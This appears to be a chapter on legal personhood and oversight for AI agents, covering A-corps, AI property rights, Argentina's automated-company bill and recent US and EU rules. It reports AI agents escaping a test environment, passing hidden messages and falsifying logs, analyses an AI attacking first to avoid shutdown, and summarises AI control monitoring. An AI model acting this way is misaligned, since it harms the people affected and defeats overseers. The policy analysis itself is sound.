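In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could be a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. He imagined an AI first advising a human trustee, then making recommendations that the human merely signs, and eventually being named trustee by someone who sees no reason to pay a human. One objection is that an AI could not compensate anyone if it mismanaged the money, to which Solum replied that it could be insured. Another is that it would lack the judgement to deal with unforeseen events.

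Solum also asked whether an AI could claim constitutional rights for its own sake, such as a right not to be owned. He thought people would have good reason to accept such a claim if the AI behaved like a person and cognitive science showed that the processes behind its behaviour resembled those of a human mind. Most later proposals are closer to his example of an AI trustee, because they would give AI legal powers to benefit humans.

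In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into the fund.

More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and other fields opposed electronic personhood in an open letter in 2018. They argued that a robot could not have the legal status of a human, because it would then have human rights. They also argued that it could not have the status of a company, because a company has humans who direct it. In 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission concluded that electronic persons were unnecessary, since people and companies could be liable for any harm the machines caused. The European Parliament had changed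 its mind by October 2020, when it declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

The open letter was right that humans direct companies, but this is a fact about existing company law, which a legislature could change.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that humans would own and AI agents would run. It would tie the agents' acts to a human owner, which provides thin identity, and would give one lasting unit something to lose, which provides thick identity. If Rosa's landlord put its heating agent in an A-corp, the arrangement would work as follows:

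1. **Registration:** The landlord registers the A-corp under a unique number and discloses that it is the owner. A change of ownership takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. **The key:** The landlord gives an AI manager a secret digital key. When the manager uses this key to sign a contract or settle a lawsuit, the law treats the act as the A-corp's own.
3. **Delegation:** The manager gives other agents limited permissions, which it can withdraw. One agent may read the thermostats but change nothing, while another may buy parts for up to $100.
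4. **Verification:** A supplier checks an agent's signature and permissions against a public register, which takes a fraction of a second. If the second agent tried to spend $500, the purchase would fail, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.
5. **Liability:** If an agent harms someone, investigators follow the signed permissions back to the A-corp and its owner. The victim can sue the A-corp, which cannot blame a disobedient subordinate, because the law does not recognise its individual agents.

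An A-corp that was sued could lose its money and therefore its computing power, so its AI manager would have a reason to choose subordinates carefully. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Claude agent running an A-corp and trying to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while another Claude wants to send the user to Copenhagen. The first might let the second look up taxis to the airport, and trust it with more only after learning that their goals were compatible. A manager that trusted the wrong agents would lose the A-corp's money, so badly run A-corps would disappear. The remaining A-corps would have reasonably consistent goals, so a fine could influence them even if regulators did not know how many agents each one contained.

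Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to use A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials first, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to act in public only through A-corps, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A lighter version of this rule would cover only risky fields such as finance, health care and driving.

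The digital signature is a weak point. Without it, they write, "the A-corp has, as far as law is concerned, done nothing." This is sensible for contracts, because a supplier can refuse an unsigned order. But the landlord's agent got into the contractor's system with someone else's password, and an agent that is breaking the law has good reason not to sign. The law would also need a rule making an A-corp responsible for whatever agents do with the computing power it pays for, and investigators would have to prove that connection without a signature.

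Competition between A-corps may not favour the law-abiding ones either. It eliminates companies that lose money, and if inspectors catch only 2 per cent of data thefts, an A-corp that steals data may outgrow its honest rivals.

### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

The profits of an A-corp ultimately belong to its human owners. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the scholars who proposed the A-corp, had gone further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that highly capable AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries on their own account, because this would make humans safer.

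Salib and Goldstein consider an AI system whose goals conflict with ours. Humans who discovered the conflict would want to shut the system down or retrain it, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to attack first. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. The payoffs below illustrate it, with the humans' first and the AI's second.

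| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans keep the peace, the AI gets a payoff of 5 by attacking and only 3 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 if it doesn't. So it attacks in either case. Humans reason the same way, and both sides end up with 1 instead of the 3 they would each get by keeping the peace.

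Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise never to shut the AI down would not solve the problem. Humans would gain nothing by keeping the promise, so the AI would have no reason to believe it. Property and contract rights are different because both sides gain from trade. Suppose the AI can sell its work and keep what it earns, and that this raises the value of peace to 10 for each side. An AI that expects humans to keep the peace will now keep it too, because it gets 10 from peace and only 5 from attacking.

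Trade does not remove the danger completely, because an AI that expects an attack should still attack first. If *p* is the probability that humans will keep the peace, the AI does better by keeping it when

10 × *p* > 5 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true if *p* is above one sixth. Without trade, no value of *p* would be high enough. Trade therefore makes peace possible between sides that trust each other a little, and a record of small bargains that both sides kept could build that trust.

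The argument depends on humans having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein appeal to the economic principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from her legal work. Similarly, an AI that did everything better than humans might still pay them for some tasks.

However, comparative advantage does not guarantee that humans will earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but farmers got rid of most of them because they cost more to feed than their work was worth. If an AI would gain 10 from trading with us but 12 from attacking us and taking the land and electricity we use, trade would not protect us. Property rights are therefore a better safeguard against AI systems that still need human workers and customers than against those that do not.

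### A fund for each agent

A more modest proposal would give an agent a fund without giving it general rights. The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo calls this a "digital peculium", after the *peculium*, the fund that Roman slaves managed for their masters. The proposal fits well with the approach of Leibo and colleagues, because a legislature could give an agent only a registered name, a fund and a duty to pay claims out of it. A shop could check the fund's balance before selling to a robot on credit. If the robot did not pay, the shop could take the money from the fund but could not take the owner's house.

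Roman law suggests that such a fund is better suited to contracts than to injuries. A merchant could refuse to deal with a slave whose fund was too small, but a person injured by a slave had no such choice. Roman law therefore required the master to pay for an injury in full or hand the slave over to the victim.

Handing over the heating agent would do little for Rosa, since the landlord could rent another copy the next day. A fund would help her only if it were large enough. If her injury cost $2 million and the fund held $50,000, she would recover 2.5 per cent of her loss. A legislature could require insurance for the rest, but then most of her compensation would come from the insurance.

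### Duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents many legal duties and hardly any rights, the opposite of a baby's legal position. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, even when their principals tell them to. They point out that language models can already read and interpret ordinary statutes, whereas earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into computer code.

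They are particularly worried about governments using AI agents. A president who wants to spy illegally on political opponents needs officials to carry out the order, and some of them may refuse or tell a court. If obedient AI agents replaced these officials, the president would no longer face that obstacle.

A law-following agent would not need to own anything or fear a fine, because it would obey the law by design. This could avoid the problem Okamoto and colleagues found, that small fines sometimes backfired. A law-following heating agent would have recognised that it had no permission to use the contractor's password, so it would never have reached the fan.

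The law is often uncertain, and it is less clear what such an agent should do in those cases. It might refuse lawful work out of caution, or adopt whichever interpretation suited its principal. Some laws are also unjust. An agent that obeyed every American law in 1850 would have helped return people who had escaped slavery. Limiting the duty to the most important laws makes such harm less likely, but someone still has to decide which laws those are.

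A duty on the agent also provides no money for the agent's victims. If the heating agent broke into the system anyway, Rosa would still have to sue the landlord or the developer. The duty might help her case, because an agent that ignored a mandatory limit would be easier to prove defective under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive.

### Argentina's automated companies

In June 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina announced a bill to create what he called "non-human corporations". MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes Article 14, which defines an "automated company" as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. The company must use its own assets to pay for damage its systems cause.

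iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that under the bill, the company would have the rights, duties and property, and a program like ChatGPT would not become a person. Some coverage, such as ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), instead describes the bill as granting legal personality to AI.

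Reports disagree about whether the original bill required a human to be in charge. CNA reported in July that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it, and that administrators who used AI to make decisions would still have to supervise the results. But University of Buenos Aires researchers cited by iProfesional found that the text allowed AI agents to replace humans on company boards. In August Patricia Bullrich, the governing party's Senate leader, announced an amendment to require responsible humans, which suggests that the original text was at best unclear. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the government decided to change the bill after weeks of objections. The Senate was still debating the bill in October.

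Like the A-corp, the bill would have humans own a company that AI runs, but it would provide weaker checks. According to El Litoral's *El Senado retomó el debate por la reforma integral*, the bill would limit the power of public registries to impose extra conditions on companies, whereas an A-corp depends on a strong registry. Yonathan Arbel told CNA that Argentina could gain a "huge competitive advantage" by welcoming AI businesses, but that giving AI agents a digital ID could improve the bill.

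The historian Yuval Noah Harari criticised Milei's plan in the *Financial Times*, where Milei had defended it. Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros* recounts that Harari had warned the World Economic Forum that governments might one day make AI models legal persons, but had not expected this to happen within four months. He accepted that AI-run companies might create enormous wealth, but feared they would give AI a universal key to financial, economic and political systems. Milei replied on X that he was already preparing an answer to calm these fears.

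They also disagreed about the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had cited as a forerunner of the limited liability company. Harari replied that the Dutch company had served its shareholders and not the people it ruled. He warned that Buenos Aires might become a new Batavia instead of a new Amsterdam. Batavia was the colonial city the company built on the ruins of Jayakarta.

Humans ran the Dutch company, so this example is better evidence of the danger of powerful companies than of machines. In 1621 its forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade. The survivors knew who was responsible but had no court that could punish the company. A human administrator would give Argentine victims someone to sue, but they would also need courts and regulators strong enough to act.

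### State bans on AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded the same things from its definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from recognising AI, animals, plants or bodies of water as legal persons. In 2025 legislators in Ohio introduced a bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-sentient and prevent people from marrying them.

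These laws would stop a court from treating the landlord's agent as a defendant, but they might not stop an agent from running a company. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but limited liability companies need not have directors. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that the founders of such a company can already agree to let software control it. Wyoming and Tennessee expressly recognise organisations that an algorithm governs. A state ban may therefore prevent an AI from claiming rights for its own sake while leaving its owners free to use a company to shield themselves from claims by the AI's victims.

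### A shield for owners

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that a legislature could make robots legal persons but argue that it should not. Their central concern is that people could use the robots to escape liability for their own conduct, and that victims would have no effective way to hold the robots to account.

Legal personality has protected humans in this way before. Twenty-two countries and the European Community had set up the International Tin Council to support the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, leaving debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the council's members did not have to pay these debts, because the council was a separate legal person. The creditors later settled for a fraction of what it owed them.

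Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability for the owners of A-corps, partly because it would encourage people to use them. Owners could still lose what they had invested. A court could make them pay more if they had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it to commit fraud. Owners who ordered wrongdoing would be personally liable, as would anyone negligent in creating the AI system.

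Courts do not always hold owners liable, however. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per taxi. The state's highest court held that the company's lack of money was not enough to let the pedestrian reach the owner's personal assets. A business could similarly put each of its AI agents in a separate A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this, which is plausible only if the law requires a substantial fund.

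A legislature could also let victims sue the A-corp in addition to everyone they can sue now. Rosa would then keep all her claims against the landlord and the developer, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's objection would be much weaker. But the landlord would have less reason to set up an A-corp voluntarily, so the law would probably have to require it.

### A defendant that cannot go to prison

Pablo Serdán, an Argentine lawyer, told Letra P that companies without humans could produce "the theft without the thief", because an AI agent could carry out a fraud but could not have criminal intent. Ordinary companies cannot go to prison, but prosecutors can often charge an executive who made or approved the decision to commit fraud. In a company that AI runs, they might find only an owner who knew nothing about the fraud.

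Defenders of the A-corp can reply that a court could take its money and computing power, which might deter its agents even if they do not fear prison. This answer is reasonable for overcharging or breach of contract. It is less satisfactory when someone dies, because many people would think a fine lets the company pay to escape punishment for a killing.

The Argentine amendment addresses this by requiring responsible humans, but such a person could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Serdán points out that auditing a system that makes thousands of decisions a second takes money and trained people, and one administrator could not review every decision. It would be fairer to punish the administrator for a decision he controlled, such as letting the system handle payments after it had cheated customers.

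### Wealth that machines control

A further objection is that legal rights would help AI systems gain control of the economy. An AI that owns property does not need to save for old age and has no heirs to divide its estate. If it started with $1 million and reinvested everything at 7 per cent a year, it would have about $868 million after a century.

Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the money from automation may go to a few AI companies. They suggest that governments could tax A-corps, keep them out of critical industries or let them grow only if they have behaved well. They also suggest that A-corps that profit from trade would help to stop any that turned against humans.

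These replies depend on governments remaining willing and able to regulate A-corps. Wealthy companies already influence the laws that apply to them, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the US Supreme Court held that companies may spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising. A legislature can give a legal person some powers and not others, so it could let A-corps own property but forbid them to spend money on politics. In the United States, their human owners would probably cite *Citizens United* to challenge such a rule.

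The danger is greater under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because the AI systems would keep their earnings instead of paying them to human owners. Taxing those earnings would slow the growth of their wealth, but it would also make peace less valuable to them. In the game above, a 60 per cent tax on the AI's 10 would leave it with 4, and attacking for 5 would again be the better choice. A government would need to tax enough to keep humans in control without giving the AI systems a reason to fight.

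### Whether an injured animal could recover

None of these proposals would by itself let an injured animal recover damages. They create new defendants or new duties, but an animal still could not bring a claim. If an A-corp had operated the taxi that killed KitKat, the shop's owner would have had the same small claim.

In 2018 the Animal Legal Defense Fund sued in Oregon on behalf of Justice, a horse whose owner had left him badly underweight and frostbitten, seeking at least $100,000 for his care and suffering. The Oregon Court of Appeals ruled in *Justice v. Vercher* (2022) that a horse cannot sue. If Oregon recognised A-corps, which are companies run by software, they could sue over damage to their servers even though a horse could not sue over his injuries.

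One common reason given for this difference is that animals cannot bear legal duties, which is why a New York court refused in 2014 to treat a chimpanzee called Tommy as a legal person. But babies can sue even though they cannot bear legal duties either. An A-corp could bear duties, which is a reason to let others sue it, but this does not explain why an animal should have no claim.

Salib and Goldstein's argument does not extend to animals, because an animal such as a horse has nothing to sell to an AI and poses no threat to it. Law-following AI would protect some animals. An agent that obeyed cruelty laws would refuse to torture a dog, but it would still run a chicken farm that met the legal standards, and its duty to obey the law would not fund treatment for any animal it hurt.

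The Whanganui River in New Zealand is a better model. Leibo and colleagues describe how it became a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle by local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor. The law does not describe the river as conscious. The government nominates one person to act on the river's behalf, and the Māori groups connected with the river nominate another. A legislature could similarly appoint guardians who can sue on behalf of injured animals.

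The guardians would also need a way to hold the money. Most American states already let people leave money in a trust for a pet, and a court can appoint someone to make sure the trustee spends it on the animal. A new law could require anyone who wrongfully injured a dog to pay into such a trust for its treatment and pain, even if the owner had spent nothing. The state would not have to recognise the dog as a person, so the law could work even in Idaho or Utah. A trust would come too late to help KitKat or Rosa's dog, but requiring payment to a fund for other animals would still give companies a reason to be careful.

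Digital minds, if they ever existed, might be worse off than animals under some of these proposals. Suppose an A-corp ran simulated people who could suffer. The A-corp could sue anyone who damaged them, but it would keep any compensation, and it might be the one hurting them. The simulated people would need a guardian who could inspect the A-corp's computers and sue it, and whom the A-corp could neither choose nor dismiss.

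## Oversight before harm occurs

Oversight means inspecting, licensing, monitoring or stopping an activity before or while it takes place, whereas a guardian who could sue on behalf of a dog would have to wait until someone injured it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when the people creating a risk understand it better than officials do, while regulation works better when those people could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both reasons for regulation apply to an agent that owns $3 million, conceals its actions and could cause a $1 billion blackout.

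A lawsuit also comes too late if the harm is irreversible. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that courts settle questions about an agent's conduct slowly and after the event.

Prior oversight burdens careful companies as well as careless ones. If every agent needed official approval, a program that recommends films would have to wait for it just as one that controls boilers would. Prior oversight is easiest to justify for agents that could do severe or irreversible damage, or that no penalty would deter.

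Bovens distinguishes control from accountability, and stopping an agent is only control. Oversight contributes to accountability when the overseer can also demand an explanation and judge it. Under present rules, a company has to give this explanation on its agent's behalf.

### Rules adopted in 2025 and 2026

Most of the new laws apply to developers of the most powerful models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts its heaviest duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These thresholds probably cover only a handful of companies today, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

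The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Rule | Main requirements | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Document models; reduce the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced ones | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; loss of market access |
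| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 1 January 2027 | Similar, plus yearly independent audits | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, adopted September 2026 | Standards for organisations that assess or audit AI | Government Operations Agency | Agency controls which organisations get official status |
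| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Nobody | None |

A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $300 million in Europe but only $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Illinois fine would do little to deter such a company, although a public lawsuit by the attorney general might embarrass it.

### Knowing which agent acted

Before anyone can demand an explanation, they need to know which agent acted and for whom. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of a system, such as one chat session with Claude 3, its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, and so establish thin identity.

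*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that authorities could then act against the particular agent causing harm. For example, a court could suspend a copy that defrauded a pensioner without shutting down other copies that schedule surgeries. But an identifier would not show whether the copies had the same goals, so it would only partly establish thick identity.

Criminals can steal identifiers, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges. Identifiers also help little unless businesses turn away agents without them. Some banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. *Law at the Speed of AI* quotes a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who explained that banks have no agreed way to verify an agent or what its customer authorised. Developers who want their agents to use bank accounts therefore have a commercial reason to adopt a common standard.

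Existing law requires much less. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people that they are automated, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This disclosure does not identify the particular machine. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require consumer agents to work under limited, revocable permissions and keep records of their actions, but The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes it only as a bill. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that it was too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work on a large scale.

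### Records and incident reports

An identifier shows which agent acted, and a log helps investigators reconstruct what happened. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes putting the agent's identifier in every log entry, making the records tamper-evident and naming a human owner accountable for the agent. The owner would need the power to stop the agent, because otherwise the company would be naming someone to blame for harm that person could not prevent.

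Incident reports bring such evidence to a forum. From 2028, developers in Illinois must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, normally allows 15 days.

After OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in, it took at least four weeks to tell the Australian government. A 72-hour rule would have shortened that delay, but not the roughly eight weeks before the discovery, because the 72 hours start only when the developer discovers what happened.

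The Illinois law would probably not cover the Medicare break-in anyway. It defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with a model that results in injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, or deception by a model of its developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was physically injured in the Hugging Face attack either. The agents falsified logs, but lawyers could dispute whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. Legislators could close this gap by requiring reports of any serious unauthorised access, including near misses.

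European officials can ask about incidents without waiting for a report. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Such questioning is close to accountability in Bovens's sense.

### Licences

A company applying for a licence has to show in advance that its product is safe enough, so its application fails if nobody understands the product's risks. When no licence is required, someone harmed by the product has to show that it was dangerous.

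No jurisdiction in the table requires a full licence to develop a powerful model. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate one in the state. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and people whom investigators can contact with questions, but the state does not assess the model before accepting the statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it.

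California's permits for driverless taxis are much closer to a real licence. After the Cruise accident in 2023, the state could take the company's cars off the road without first convicting anyone of a crime.

### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

Under the Illinois law, outside auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), New York required only one independent audit, when a developer first became large enough for its law to apply.

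TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. This reply does not fully answer the objection, because two competent firms could still apply different standards. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety plan, so a developer with an undemanding plan could pass easily.

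California's new laws may help with standards. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the law requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards and set up a system for designating independent verification organisations by 2028. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer being sued had taken reasonable care if its model was certified. Legislators dropped this presumption, which protects claimants like Rosa but gives developers less reason to seek certification.

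In Illinois, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in Gujarat, India, hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and their factories cut pollution. Illinois could make its audits more reliable by assigning auditors in the same way.

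A yearly audit may also miss events that take only days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. No regulator can penalise either company for breaking its promise. American nuclear regulation has a stronger version, with government inspectors working full-time at each power plant.

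OpenAI's own staff noticed some of the messages that its agents were leaving for one another in May, but failed to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the messages too, but would have helped only if they recognised the danger and had either the authority to stop the test or a regulator to call.

### Taking a system off the market

The European Commission has the strongest powers over models already in use. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can also evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

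An order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt a company more than a fine would, according to Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Such orders can work. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about a month later with new privacy measures.

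Such an order can prevent further harm even if the agent does not care about penalties, but somebody must be able to carry it out. The Commission can keep an American company's product out of Europe, but it cannot turn the product off in California. No one can reliably recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

American officials can ask a court for similar restrictions. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state is seeking an injunction as well as civil penalties. An injunction takes longer to get than a regulator's order because the state must first persuade a judge.

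### Building the law into the agent's permissions

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Natasha Blycha and colleagues, combines several of these instruments in a system that could check an agent's actions as they happen. The November 2026 paper calls it the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Its main parts are:

- **An independent registry**, which records each agent and the person or company legally responsible for it.
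- **A smart legal instrument**, a legal document that software can apply, which sets out what the agent may do and can include relevant legislation.
- **A legal interlock**, which checks each action covered by the instrument and can block it.
- **A legal envelope**, which carries proof of the agent's authority when it deals with another organisation.

If Rosa's landlord had used this system, the instrument might have let the heating agent read thermostats and change room temperatures, but not access anyone else's computers. When the agent tried to use the contractor's password, the interlock should have blocked the login, and the fan would have stayed on. The A-corp's digital signature would not have prevented the login.

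The interlock can stop only the actions that pass through it, and OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment by routes their developers had overlooked. The interlock's rules would also be difficult to draft. If the landlord had given the agent permission to control the fans, the interlock would have had to recognise that turning off this fan was dangerous.

Blycha and colleagues accept that AULA would not remove every risk, and that its benefits depend on how many people register their agents. They are running simulations to compare it with existing safeguards. They argue that companies that build agents should not run the legal infrastructure governing those agents, because nobody should judge their own case. But a government could misuse a registry too, for example by revoking permission for agents that worked for its critics, so owners would need a right to appeal to a court.

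### Overseeing enhanced people

Regulators already oversee many technologies that might enhance people, but mostly to protect the users. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. The FDA approved modafinil for sleep disorders, but a doctor may also prescribe it to a healthy surgeon. The FDA never assessed how that use would affect the surgeon's patients.

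Drug regulators sometimes also consider risks to people other than the patient. In 2013 the FDA told manufacturers to halve the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, because enough of the drug could remain in their blood the next morning to impair driving.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers some products with no medical purpose, including equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. Manufacturers must consider the safety of bystanders as well as users, and national authorities can order dangerous devices off the market. But these rules concern dangers from the device itself, so a stimulator that worked perfectly would count as safe even if it helped someone concentrate while committing fraud.

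In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-therapeutic use in children, and warns about employers monitoring their workers' brains. It focuses on what companies, employers and governments might do to people who use neurotechnology, and gives much less guidance on what those users might do to others.

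Anti-doping rules come closer to overseeing enhanced people for the sake of others, in this case rival athletes. Top athletes must name a place where testers can find them during a set hour each day. Three missed tests or filing failures in a year can lead to a two-year ban.

It would be unfair to apply such intrusive rules to everyone with an enhancement, because most of them would have done nothing wrong. Enhanced people also have privacy to lose, unlike a machine that feels nothing. Governments would do better to regulate dangerous activities, as aviation authorities already do when they ground pilots whose medicines impair their judgement. A licence to fly or operate could take account of an enhancement without treating the enhanced person as a suspect. This approach would not cover an enhanced fraudster whose work needed no licence.

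### When the company holds the evidence

Overseers often depend on the companies they oversee for information. An open letter to European leaders, which Uuk summarises, complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. A company might withhold bad news or not know what its agents have done.

Officials can reduce this dependence by testing models themselves. The European Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But a model may behave differently in a test, and a regulator's test would not have reproduced the software store that OpenAI's agents used to communicate.

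Employees are another source of information. The EU's AI Office has an anonymous channel for people who work with AI developers, and Illinois will forbid developers to retaliate against staff who report serious dangers. The public has fewer options in Europe. Someone in Rosa's position could not use the EU's general complaints tool to report a breach by a general-purpose model developer, because the tool does not cover those developers' duties.

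Tax authorities have a similar problem with self-reported income. They solve much of it by requiring employers and banks to report payments separately, so a false return will not match the other records. AI regulators could likewise require cloud companies to report large uses of computing power. This would make secret training harder, though it would not show what a model had learned.

### Using AI to inspect AI

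Regulators have small staffs that cannot read the records of billions of agents, so they will need AI to help. Critics can object that this only moves the problem, because someone must then check the AI inspector. If the inspector is a copy of the model it inspects, the two might also make the same mistakes or help each other.

An inspector does not have to be as capable as the agent it inspects. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues treated GPT-4 as if it were trying to hide flaws in computer code. They used the weaker but more trusted GPT-3.5 to select suspicious code, and people reviewed a small part of it. These methods caught substantially more flaws than simpler safeguards.

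Using several different inspectors also helps. If one program misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions, adding a second that misses as many but makes unrelated mistakes would leave only 1 per cent undetected. A copy of the first might miss the same 10 per cent. Regulators could plant test violations to measure how many each inspector catches.

These replies are convincing as long as people can check a sample of the results. They would be weaker if agents learned to act in ways that neither the inspecting program nor a human reviewer could recognise as dangerous. This may already be a practical concern, since the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

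### Rules that leave animals out

Few of these rules protect animals. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Farm animals count only through their market value, and wild animals that nobody owns do not count. An agent could poison a river full of fish without its developer having to report it.

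Defenders of the law can reply that it concerns disasters and that separate laws cover animals. Some safeguards would also protect animals indirectly. For example, an order keeping a dangerous agent away from boilers would protect Rosa's dog as well as Rosa. But that reply does not address harm to animals from a system that is working as its owner intended, as on an automated chicken farm.

Legislators could add serious harm to animals to the incidents that developers must report. They could also require licences, as Britain does for animal experiments. Researchers there need official permission before carrying out a harmful procedure on a vertebrate or an octopus, and officials must weigh the expected harm against the benefits. A similar rule could make a poultry company explain how an AI system would affect its chickens before the system runs its sheds. British researchers still carried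 out about 2.7 million procedures on animals in 2023, so the rule would help the chickens only if officials were willing to refuse some applications.
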